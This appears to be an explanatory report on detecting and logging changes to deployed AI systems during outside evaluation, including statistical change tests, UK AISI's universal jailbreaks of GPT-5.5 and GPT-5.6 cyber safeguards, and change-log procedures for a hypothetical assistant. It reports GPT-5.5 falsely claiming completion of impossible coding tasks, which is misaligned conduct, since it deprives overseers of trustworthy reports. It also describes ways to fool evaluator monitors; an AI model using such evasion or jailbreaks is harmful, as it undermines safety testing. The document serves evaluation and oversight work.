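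Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that send anything from none to all of their traffic to a substitute model, and averaged the rank test's power over that range. The test averaged 0.64 for a 4-bit version of one Llama model and 0.39 for a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma, compared with 0.63 and 0.21 for model equality testing. When the provider had secretly added a system prompt telling the model to ignore its rules, the rank test averaged between 0.86 and 0.90. But for 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it averaged 0.049, which is about what guessing would achieve at a 5% false-alarm rate.

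A check needs only 100 short answers from the API, but the evaluator also has to generate 10,000 on its own hardware. That requires the weights, which rules out closed models. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tested the method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

Zhu and colleagues' test is less affected by trivial differences than model equality testing, which reported a difference in every trial of Mistral on Hugging Face's service. They traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer, which put the characters out of line with the reference. Once they restored the space, model equality testing's detection rate fell to 21%.

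### Reading the probabilities

Before producing a token, a model calculates a probability for every token it could choose. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities, called log-probabilities, with each answer. These give an evaluator far more information than the chosen token alone. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 58%, an evaluator who sees only the chosen token would need thousands of answers to notice.

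In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Batching makes each candidate token's log-probability fluctuate, so they average it over a set of requests, then do the same for a later set. The test statistic is the absolute difference between a token's two averages, averaged across tokens. With two tokens whose averages move by 0.06 and 0.02, the statistic is 0.04. As in model equality testing, they shuffle the answers between the two sets to check whether chance could explain the result.

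To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise. They measured how often a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
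| Repeating 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Log-probability tracking could reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas model equality testing could reliably detect removal only when half the weights were missing. All three methods were poor at detecting changes made with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. After one training step on one of the models, LoRA had changed the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had.

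Log-probability tracking requires the provider to return log probabilities. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A provider can also make the test more expensive, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A change that affects only the later part of an answer, such as a setting that makes the model stop sooner, may leave the first token unchanged.

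### Prompts on the border between two tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gets similar sensitivity without log-probabilities. The method, black-box border input tracking (B3IT), relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token.

A model gives each possible token a score called a logit. When only two tokens matter, the preferred one appears with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)), where g is the gap between their logits and T is the temperature. In a tie, g is 0 and each token appears half the time. Suppose an update shifts the gap to 0.1.

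| Temperature | Preferred token before | Preferred token after | Requests needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% | about 6,300 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 73.1% | about 66 |

The last column assumes a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The usual sample-size formula for comparing two proportions p and q is then (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)². At temperature 0.1 this gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.197) / 0.231², so the evaluator needs about 66 answers from before the update and 66 from after it. The same update is much easier to detect at the lower temperature.

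Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect when one token is clearly ahead. With a gap of 2 at temperature 0.1, the second token appears about twice in a billion answers. If the gap grows to 2.1, that token appears even less often, and no affordable test would detect the change.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For two tokens, the strength of the signal from a small change in the gap is proportional to p(1 − p) / T², where p is one token's probability and T is the temperature. In a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 0.25 as the temperature falls, so the signal grows without limit. Cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.1 makes it a hundred times stronger. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T² as the temperature approaches 0, so the signal disappears.

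Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers store logits with limited precision, so close values can round to the same number. Batching also disturbs nearly tied tokens. The resulting variation makes exact matching unreliable, but it helps the evaluator find border inputs. The evaluator sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Finding one border input took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints tested.

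The evaluator then samples each border input 50 times as a reference and returns later for a few more answers. After a small change to the model, one of the tied tokens usually wins every time. Three identical answers to a single input aren't enough to establish a change, because two evenly tied tokens will produce them 25% of the time by chance. Chauvin and colleagues therefore use five inputs with three answers each. If the ties are even and the model hasn't changed, the chance that all five inputs give three identical answers is about 1 in 1,000.

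On altered open models, B3IT scored 0.9 on the same scale as log-probability tracking, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. Model equality testing scored 0.88 but cost $67, even after Chauvin and colleagues adapted it to temperature 0.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the figure may not hold for the most capable models. The method failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. Knowing one model's border inputs barely helps in finding another's, so an evaluator has to search again after a model is replaced.

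### Testing a relay service

A relay sells access to other companies' models through a single API, so it could charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this, based on the tendency of different models to favour different answers when asked to choose at random. For example, when asked to pick a number, one model may favour 7 and another 4.

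The test has five multiple-choice prompts, two in Chinese and three in English. The evaluator sends each prompt 1,000 times to a trusted source, usually the developer's own API, and then 50 times to the relay. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares how often the two services gave each answer. If a prompt offered only 4 and 7, and the trusted source returned 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers while the relay returned it in 15 of 50, the p-value would be about 0.00003.

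The evaluator then combines the five p-values with the Cauchy combination test, which gives very small values much more weight than middling ones. Miao and colleagues first raise any p-value below 0.0001 to that figure. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four show no sign of a change, with p-values of 0.5, the combined p-value is still 0.0005. A simple average would be about 0.4, so the evaluator would miss the substitution.

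The researchers compared 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in all 240 combinations of one model posing as another. The test distinguished the genuine model from a substitute even when both came from the same family, such as Claude or DeepSeek. For the four models they examined most closely, it was right more than 99.5% of the time. A 250-request check of one of these four cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The reference answers cost up to $0.96 but can be reused.

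In simulations, the test could also identify the substitute with 98% accuracy from five answers per prompt. This works only if the evaluator has reference answers for the substitute. Miao and colleagues haven't tried the test on a live relay that sends only some of its traffic to another model.

A changed configuration can trigger the same alarm as a changed model. When the researchers added instructions such as to answer in lowercase or in JSON, the test reported a difference for DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time, though the model was the same. These are false alarms for someone who only wants to know whether a relay has swapped the model, but correct detections for an evaluator checking a system description, because the system prompt is part of the system under test. However, the test doesn't reliably detect configuration changes. For Claude and DeepSeek, some of the largest changes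 tested never triggered an alarm.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Log-probability tracking is cheap enough to run constantly. Chauvin and colleagues used it to check 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They didn't follow every endpoint for the whole period, so the table gives the total time they observed each provider's endpoints.

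| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the providers knew when the systems had really changed. The researchers therefore couldn't count their false alarms or the changes they missed. They wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

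Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rate of change also seems to have been higher. If xAI, OpenAI and Azure account for all the closed models, those had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, while the open ones had 34 in 31.5, or about four times the rate. A host can change how it serves a model even when the weights are public. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate events.

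Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only when the difference between one day's answers and the next day's exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They needed a strict threshold because 42.8 endpoint-years of hourly checks is about 375,000 tests. If nothing had ever changed, the usual 5% rule would still have produced nearly 19,000 alarms, or about 500 for each change they reported, and a 0.1% rule would have produced 375.

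A strict threshold also misses small and gradual changes. The 37 detections could therefore include some false alarms and leave out many real changes, so the rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year is a poor estimate of how often providers alter their systems. The detections do show that large, lasting shifts happen while the name stays the same.

A provider's public changelog can confirm a detected change. Chauvin and colleagues later monitored 53 endpoints with border inputs, once a day for 23 days, and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that on 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. For two others, involving a DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, the researchers' only supporting evidence was a similar redirection at Together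 AI a few days earlier.

### Changes the developer did not intend

Some changes go unannounced because the developer doesn't know about them. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made Claude's answers worse, as the company explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic said the faults alone were responsible and that it never reduces quality because of demand.

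From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for a longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

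On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The model occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious errors in code. The third fault also began around then, when engineers rewrote the code that selects the next token. They removed an older workaround that had been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chips. The bug sometimes discarded the most probable token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

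Anthropic's own evaluations missed all this. The company said the evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, which keeps benchmark scores up. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had begun complaining in early August, but their reports described different symptoms on different platforms and pointed to no single cause. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use.

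An outside monitor might have missed the routing error too. If each request had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a monitor sending one request an hour would have had only an 18% chance of encountering the fault in a day. Routing was also "sticky": follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. One evaluator could therefore have received consistently poor answers while another saw nothing wrong. The fault was also far rarer elsewhere, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, so test results from there would have been weak evidence about Anthropic's own API.

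If an evaluator had tested Sonnet 4 that August, the weights, the snapshot name and any system description Anthropic had written in good faith would all have been correct. Regular statistical checks during a test give an evaluator some chance of learning that the results came from a faulty system.

### What a statistical alarm leaves open

None of these tests can identify which component changed. New weights, an edited system prompt and a compiler fault can all shift the answers, and Chauvin and colleagues deliberately don't try to tell them apart, since any of them could make results impossible to reproduce. An evaluator may be able to narrow the possibilities, but usually only the provider can confirm what changed. For example, if the same snapshot changes at one host but not at another, the first host's software is a more likely cause than the developer's training.

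The size of the statistical difference does not show whether a change matters for safety. One of the 37 suspected changes, at Chutes, altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, probably because someone had made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. Log-probability tracking can also detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may have no effect that a user would notice.

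Some changes that matter a great deal for safety would not trigger a general monitor. When Osmere replaced Pellwright's input classifier on 14 September, an evaluator sending the letter "x" every hour would have seen no change, because both versions let "x" through. The 200 malicious requests did reveal the replacement. The number blocked rose from 150 to 182, which would happen by chance only about twice in 100,000 trials. Evaluators who want to know whether a safety result still holds should therefore run a cheap general monitor and also repeat some of the prompts behind that result. Even that won't reveal a dangerous behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations.

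A provider could deceive evaluators by storing its old answers to "x" and continuing to return them after an update. A relay could recognise a customer who asks for a random number 50 times and send those requests to the genuine model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such tricks would leave inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage a provider more than an undisclosed update would. The second claim is plausible for a large company with a reputation to protect, but much less so for an anonymous reseller.

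Osmere could evade all of these tests even more easily by keeping the old system running only for its evaluators' test accounts. Evaluators can make this harder by buying an ordinary customer account, where the terms of service allow it, and sending the kind of prompts that programmers send. Osmere would then have to guess which customers were evaluators.

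## Recording and communicating changes while testing is under way

When a developer knows about a change, it can tell the evaluators. It will probably need to, because outside testing often takes place in the last weeks before release, when the developer is still working on the system.

Developers may continue training a model while evaluators test it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 23 April. The released model differed slightly from those checkpoints, so SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations and report any differences as needed.

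Evaluators also cause changes. A team that finds a hole in a safeguard expects the developer to close it, and some fixes are quick. For example, OpenAI keeps GPT-5.5's rules on when to ask for confirmation in the system message, partly so it can update them quickly if it finds a problem.

The AI Security Institute describes rigorous testing on tight timelines, particularly before deployment, as a key challenge. If the developer finishes a fix two days before launch, customers may receive it before any outsider has tested it.

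### Freezing, rounds and continuous change

Osmere can freeze the evaluators' copy of Pellwright while continuing to develop its own copy. All results then apply to the same configuration, so evaluators who started a week apart can compare figures. This suits capability tests, which can take weeks and depend heavily on the weights. Osmere has to pay for servers and staff to keep the old version running, and by the end of a six-week test that version may be well behind the one on sale. A freeze is less suitable for testing a safeguard with a known flaw, because evaluators would spend their remaining time attacking a safeguard Osmere has already repaired.

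Testing in numbered rounds avoids that problem. Evaluators test one fixed version for perhaps a week, Osmere fixes the problems they found, and they test the new version to learn whether the fixes worked. But each round that finds a problem requires another, and there may not be time for it before the release date. Evaluators also improve with practice, so if they take ten hours to get past the safeguards in the first round and four in the third, the safeguards may have become weaker, or the team may have learned how the safeguards work.

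The third choice is to let the system change and log every change. This is often the only practical choice for a live service, since Osmere can't leave customers exposed to a fault during a test. It interferes least with development but produces the least precise figures. If an evaluator sends 500 malicious requests over a period with nine changes, each of the ten configurations receives about 50 requests. A block rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 500 requests, but about 12 points with 50.

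Osmere should keep a log whichever arrangement it chooses, because a freeze can fail by accident. For example, an engineer might update a classifier that the frozen copy shares with the public product. Rounds are usually best for safeguards, if the schedule leaves time to test again after the last repair.

### Safeguard testing for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave UK AISI a representative launch checkpoint and another with reduced refusals for testing cyber capabilities. UK AISI also tested the safeguards against cyber misuse, which included refusal training and a two-stage monitor. The monitor uses a fast classifier to pick out content about cybersecurity and a reasoning model to then block high-risk responses.

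UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different forbidden requests. It produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. UK AISI would normally have attacked the updated system to see whether the changes worked, but the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration issue, and UK AISI couldn't verify the final configuration. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card what the issue was or why UK AISI didn't get a corrected version before launch.

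Some other evidence about the final safeguards comes from outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They tested several successive configurations and found later ones more robust against previously seen attacks. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. It describes the campaigns separately from UK AISI's work, so readers can't tell whether the blocked attacks included UK AISI's. The repairs may have worked well, but UK AISI's result is evidence only about the configuration it managed to test.

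A short acceptance test at the start of a round can catch some mistakes of this kind. The developer gives evaluators a few requests that the old safeguards allow and the new ones should block. If the requests get through, the evaluators know immediately that something is wrong with their version, and the developer may still have time to replace it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing by UK AISI on the next model family. OpenAI gave UK AISI the exact wording of its policies, the monitor's reasoning, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system in response, and UK AISI tested it again. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long agent tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

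By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month from 3 June, and OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch.

A successful repair can be evidence only about the attack it was tested against. The strongest universal jailbreak found by OpenAI's own automated search succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, before OpenAI added further mitigations, and on 0% afterwards. With blocking switched off, the same attack succeeded on 83.0% of tasks, so the model could still do the work and the safeguards were stopping the attack. But the 0% applies only to that attack, and UK AISI kept finding others.

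The GPT-5.6 rounds produced better evidence than the GPT-5.5 test because UK AISI could attack the system again after OpenAI had changed it. The results were also less reassuring, since blocking the known attacks didn't prevent similar ones. OpenAI doesn't report the number of rounds, their dates, the safeguard version tested in each, or whether UK AISI confirmed the last fixes. With that information, readers could see whether successful attacks were taking longer to develop.

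A staged release can allow time for another round of testing. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and said it would continue testing before releasing the models more broadly. Fewer people have access during a preview, so a problem discovered late does less damage.

### Giving notice of a change

Companies announce new models more reliably than changes to existing ones. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine providers they scored publish release notes or a changelog. Only two flag changes relevant to safety, and only two offer a changelog that software can read.

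OpenAI publishes a fairly detailed record. Its GPT-5.6 card has a change log, and a passage on automated attacks is labelled "Added August 3, 2026". When OpenAI updated models in the family that month, it reassessed them and kept the same safeguards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists similar documents for later models, including an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October 2026.

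An evaluator in the middle of a test needs more detail than these public notices contain, and needs it sooner. Legal duties to update documentation mostly benefit regulators, so evaluators have to get the terms they need into their access agreements. Osmere could use the following procedure.

One named person at Osmere, the change owner, approves every change to the system under test and notifies evaluators. The change owner announces planned changes at least two working days in advance, so that evaluators can finish a batch of tests or take a last measurement of the old version. For an urgent repair, the change owner notifies them when the change begins. If an evaluator's statistical monitor raises an alarm that matches no entry in the log, the evaluator reports it, and the change owner has one working day to confirm or deny a change in writing.

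Abraham and Bucknall treat a change as disclosed only if the provider links it to a named version and an effective date. Evaluators also need to know which component changed and why, which earlier results the change affects, and which tests to repeat. The record of the change should give the hash of the full component list before and after, and name the person who classified the change.

The effective date should include the start and end times of the rollout, because providers may update their servers gradually. If Osmere takes 90 minutes to install a new classifier, an evaluator's request could reach the old classifier and the next request could reach the new one. Evaluators can pause testing during the rollout or discard the answers they collected during it.

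Osmere proposes the classification, since at first only Osmere knows exactly what changed. Each evaluator then decides whether its own results still stand. If Osmere and an evaluator disagree, the log records both opinions and marks the result as suspended until someone repeats the test.

All evaluators should receive the same entry at the same time from the same log. Details that only some evaluators are allowed to see can go in an annex with the same entry number, so that the others know the annex exists. A team deliberately working without the full description gets only the new version number and the time of the change.

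The reason for a change can be sensitive. If Osmere writes that one team got harmful code past the input classifier, it reveals that team's unpublished finding and may lead every other team to test the same weakness. Until the first team publishes, Osmere need only give the reason as "outside finding, safeguard".

### Three changes to Pellwright

Suppose three outside teams test Pellwright in September. The repair team counts the software faults it fixes. The safeguards team sends Pellwright malicious requests and checks that it can't reach the open internet. The honesty team checks whether Pellwright admits when a repair has failed. Osmere makes three changes during the month and logs them as follows.

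| Field | Prompt edit | New input classifier | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 | 1.1.0 to 2.0.0 | 2.0.0 to 3.0.0 |
| Notice sent | 2026-09-03, 09:00 UTC | 2026-09-10, 09:00 UTC | 2026-09-17, 09:00 UTC |
| Rollout (UTC) | 2026-09-08, 09:00–09:05 | 2026-09-14, 10:00–11:30 | 2026-09-22, 09:00–12:00 |
| Change | Prompt 15 replaces prompt 14 and limits the explanation of each edit to two sentences | Version 6 replaces version 5; threshold stays at 0.80 | Snapshot pellwright-2026-09-21 replaces pellwright-2026-08-24 |
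| Reason | Customers found explanations too long | Outside finding, safeguard | Further training on large projects |
| List hash | a640…d7b1 to 51d0…7a9e | 51d0…7a9e to c83b…06f4 | c83b…06f4 to 2e95…b8c7 |
| Results that stand | Repairs, input classifier, internet restrictions | Honesty, internet restrictions; repairs after a check | Input classifier, internet restrictions |
| Tests to repeat | Honesty | Malicious requests | Repairs, honesty, refusals |

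Osmere classifies the prompt edit as minor and records its reasons, which are that the repair test scores only the code, not the explanation, and that the input classifier receives only the user's request. The honesty team disagrees with that classification for its own results, because a two-sentence limit on explanations leaves less room to mention that a repair failed. In a comparable test by Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI. An instruction about the length of explanations could change such a rate. The version number stays at 1.1.0, but the honesty result is marked as suspended in the log until the team repeats its test.

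The classifier gets a new major version number under Osmere's rule. Because the notice came four days ahead, the safeguards team can do a bridge run, sending the same 200 malicious requests before and after the change. The number blocked rises from 150 to 182, as described earlier.

The increase of 32 may overstate the improvement. The safeguards team had reported the weakness to Osmere with examples, and Osmere used them to build version 6. Suppose 40 of the 200 requests closely resemble those examples. Version 5 blocked 10 of the 40, and version 6 blocks all of them. Of the other 160, version 5 blocked 140 and version 6 blocks 142, a difference that could easily be chance. In that case, the repair worked on the attacks Osmere knew about, but there is little evidence that it helped against others. The team therefore needs to repeat the old requests to check the repair and add new ones to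 see how far it extends.

The repair results also need checking, because a stricter classifier might block harmless work. The repair team can send its 100 tasks through the new classifier without running the coding assistant. If the classifier blocks none of them, the earlier results remain valid.

The new checkpoint affects almost everything, because the weights influence what Pellwright writes, what it refuses and how it uses its tools. The input classifier's result still holds because that classifier examines the user's request before it reaches the model. The same might not be true of GPT-5.6's activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer. OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model, so new weights may require a new classifier.

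The internet restriction also remains in place, because the container enforces it regardless of which model runs inside it. But evaluators would need to repeat any test of whether Pellwright tries to get around the restriction.

The earlier repair score remains correct for the August snapshot. If the repair team has only a week of access left when it receives the notice on 17 September, it might reasonably ask Osmere to keep that snapshot running so that it can finish the test on the same version. Its report would then need to state that Osmere replaced the snapshot on 22 September.

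### Rules for repeating tests

The AI Security Institute's list of reasons to retest includes both system changes, such as significant model updates and newly linked tools, and events outside the developer's control. A new agent framework or a newly discovered way around safeguards can make a system more dangerous even if the developer hasn't changed it. Osmere's version numbers wouldn't change after such an event, so its log needs a place to record it.

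Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger. A capability trigger requires full re-evaluation when a change shifts benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a new dangerous capability. A drift trigger requires the provider to update its documentation when answers to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold. A component trigger requires the provider to log, within a fixed period, any change to components such as the system prompt, a classifier, routing, tool access or the tokenizer.

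The proposal offers its thresholds as illustrations and leaves open how to calibrate them. It is also difficult to apply in practice, because somebody has to test the changed system to find out whether a capability trigger applies. The AI Security Institute's tiered testing is one way to limit this work. Evaluators start with quick automated tests and do more intensive work only if the results are concerning or surprising. Quick tests can miss real problems, though, and the Institute considers it an open question how far they can replace deeper ones.

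Brundage and colleagues focus on findings rather than changes, and want a finding to lapse when the conditions it depends on no longer hold. They would combine periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of API behaviour and configuration.

How long a finding stays valid depends on the conditions attached to it. If the repair team ties its result to the hash of Pellwright's full component list, the result lapses on 8 September because of a prompt edit about the length of explanations. If the team names only the weights, tools and harness, the result remains valid after both the prompt edit and the new classifier. Naming fewer components keeps more results valid, but the team has to be right about what its test depends on.

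Security certifiers have dealt with a similar problem under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products such as smart cards. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets minimum requirements for keeping a certificate valid after a product changes. An impact analysis report records what the change affects. JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices* explains that the original certificate also covers a changed product that has gone through the maintenance process. Changes not handled through maintenance require re-evaluation.

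For the European version of the scheme, the European Commission (2025) defines a major change as any change to the product or its environment that "may adversely impact the assurance" in the certificate. Major changes require re-evaluation. Minor changes often have a limited effect on that assurance. An unchanged product can need re-assessment if the threats to it change. If the product fails the re-assessment, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

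None of these rules was written for Pellwright, and the Common Criteria rules weren't written for AI models, but all of these rules would probably apply to Pellwright's three changes as follows.

| Rule | Prompt edit | New input classifier | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's list | Not among the examples | Not among the examples | Test again if the update is significant |
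| Abraham and Bucknall's triggers | Log it; update documents if answers drift | Log it; re-evaluate fully if refusals change significantly | Depends on the measured change in behaviour |
| Brundage and colleagues' conditions | Lapses if the finding depends on the prompt | Lapses if the finding depends on the classifier | Most findings about behaviour lapse |
| European Common Criteria rules | Minor if the effect on assurance is limited | Major if it could weaken protection | Major if it could weaken protection |
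| Osmere's version numbers | Minor | Major | Major |

Osmere's rule is the easiest to apply because it depends mainly on which component changed, but it will sometimes require tests that turn out to be unnecessary. The European rule depends on the change's possible effect and covers only harm to the certified assurance. That makes sense for a certificate, since a customer loses nothing if the product becomes more secure. It works less well for a measurement, because a published block rate of 75% is wrong for the new classifier even if the true rate has risen to 91%.

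For Pellwright, combining several rules would work better than relying on any one. A change to a component would trigger a log entry and a quick test, a surprising result would trigger a full test, and each published finding would list the components it depends on.

### Gaming, small changes and too many notices

A developer that knows how evaluators measure a threshold can game it. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers may optimise for the reference tests while behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders tests that the provider never sees, but they don't expect either measure to remove the problem. Component triggers are harder to game, because whether Osmere replaced the classifier is a yes-or-no question. Osmere could still fail to report the replacement, so evaluators need their own monitoring.

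Thresholds can also miss a large change made in good faith through a series of small updates. Suppose Osmere has to re-evaluate Pellwright whenever the block rate moves by 5 percentage points, and it makes six updates that each lower the rate by 2 points. If Osmere compares each version only with the one before it, the rate falls from 75% to 63% without triggering a new evaluation. If it instead compares each version with the last one that received a full evaluation, the third update triggers a new evaluation because the total drop reaches 6 points.

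This works only if the test is large enough. With 200 requests in each run, treated as random samples, the measured rate would differ between runs by 5 percentage points or more about a quarter of the time, even if nothing had changed. Osmere would need about 580 requests in each run to reduce these false alarms to one in twenty comparisons.

Small changes can also combine in ways that no single test measures. A longer time limit for commands and one more approved software library may each be harmless, but together they might allow Pellwright to download and run something that used to time out. An expiry date on test results provides some protection, as with the certificates in the European scheme. Osmere could agree that every result lapses after three months or five minor versions, whichever comes first, even if each version seemed harmless.

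The volume of notices is a more practical objection. If Osmere makes four changes a week during a twelve-week test, evaluators receive 48 notices. At half an hour each, a team of three loses 24 hours of work, and after the first twenty it may stop reading them carefully. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist too, since disclosure rules raise their costs and expose them to more audits, but reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal requirements for disclosing changes.

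The notices could be sorted by type of change, as in draft guidance from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services. The guidance separates routine recurring changes from adaptive and transformative ones. Routine changes are the regular maintenance that staff or software carry out every day, even when it affects the service's security. Replacing all the physical firewalls to fix a vulnerability would not count as routine.

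AI evaluators can't adopt that distinction unchanged. A developer might adjust a classifier's threshold every day, which would make the adjustments routine, but each one could alter the result of a safeguards test. Sorting notices by what the evaluator is measuring is safer. The repair team could receive immediate notice of changes to the weights, tools and harness, and a weekly summary of the rest. The safeguards team would ask for immediate notice of classifier changes. Both teams could open the complete log at any time.

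If the log is machine-readable, the evaluator's software can do much of the reading. It would look up each new list hash in the log and alert the team only when a component that their test depends on has changed.

The European scheme also reduces the burden by assessing the process for making changes. If a certificate includes an assessed patch management process, the holder can apply patches under that process. Evaluators could similarly examine how Osmere tests and releases small prompt edits, agree on which edits qualify, and inspect a random few each month. They should exclude safeguards from this arrangement, because a small edit to a classifier can change what they are trying to measure. A very small team may still do better to ask for a freeze and read a single notice when it ends.

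## Keeping results comparable across versions, evaluators and test setups

Evaluators know from the change log that Osmere replaced Pellwright's weights on 22 September. To learn whether Pellwright improved, they have to compare scores from before and after that date. A change in the harness, the budget or the scoring could also account for any difference.

What evaluators should hold constant depends on what they want to claim. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim and sets out a way of testing for each. To show what a system can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably put together, including the harness, tools and budget. To compare systems, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and run every system in the same harness or the same small set of harnesses, chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack the relevant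 adversary could manage within a stated budget.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* separates how a model produces answers from how evaluators score them. Evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. They can vary the prompts and settings to find out what each model can do at its best, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents. The current guidance doesn't cover safeguard tests, but its scoring rule applies equally well to them. If two teams attack Pellwright and only one counts a partial answer as a success, their success rates aren't comparable.

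A single test often can't measure both how much a system can do and how it compares with another. Suppose one coding assistant completes 30 of 100 tasks in a simple harness and 60 in the harness its developer built for it, while a rival completes 40 in the simple harness and 50 in its own. The rival is better under identical conditions, but the first assistant can do more when each uses its own harness. An evaluator who used only the simple harness would rank the two fairly for that harness but underestimate what both can do.

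### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

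| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
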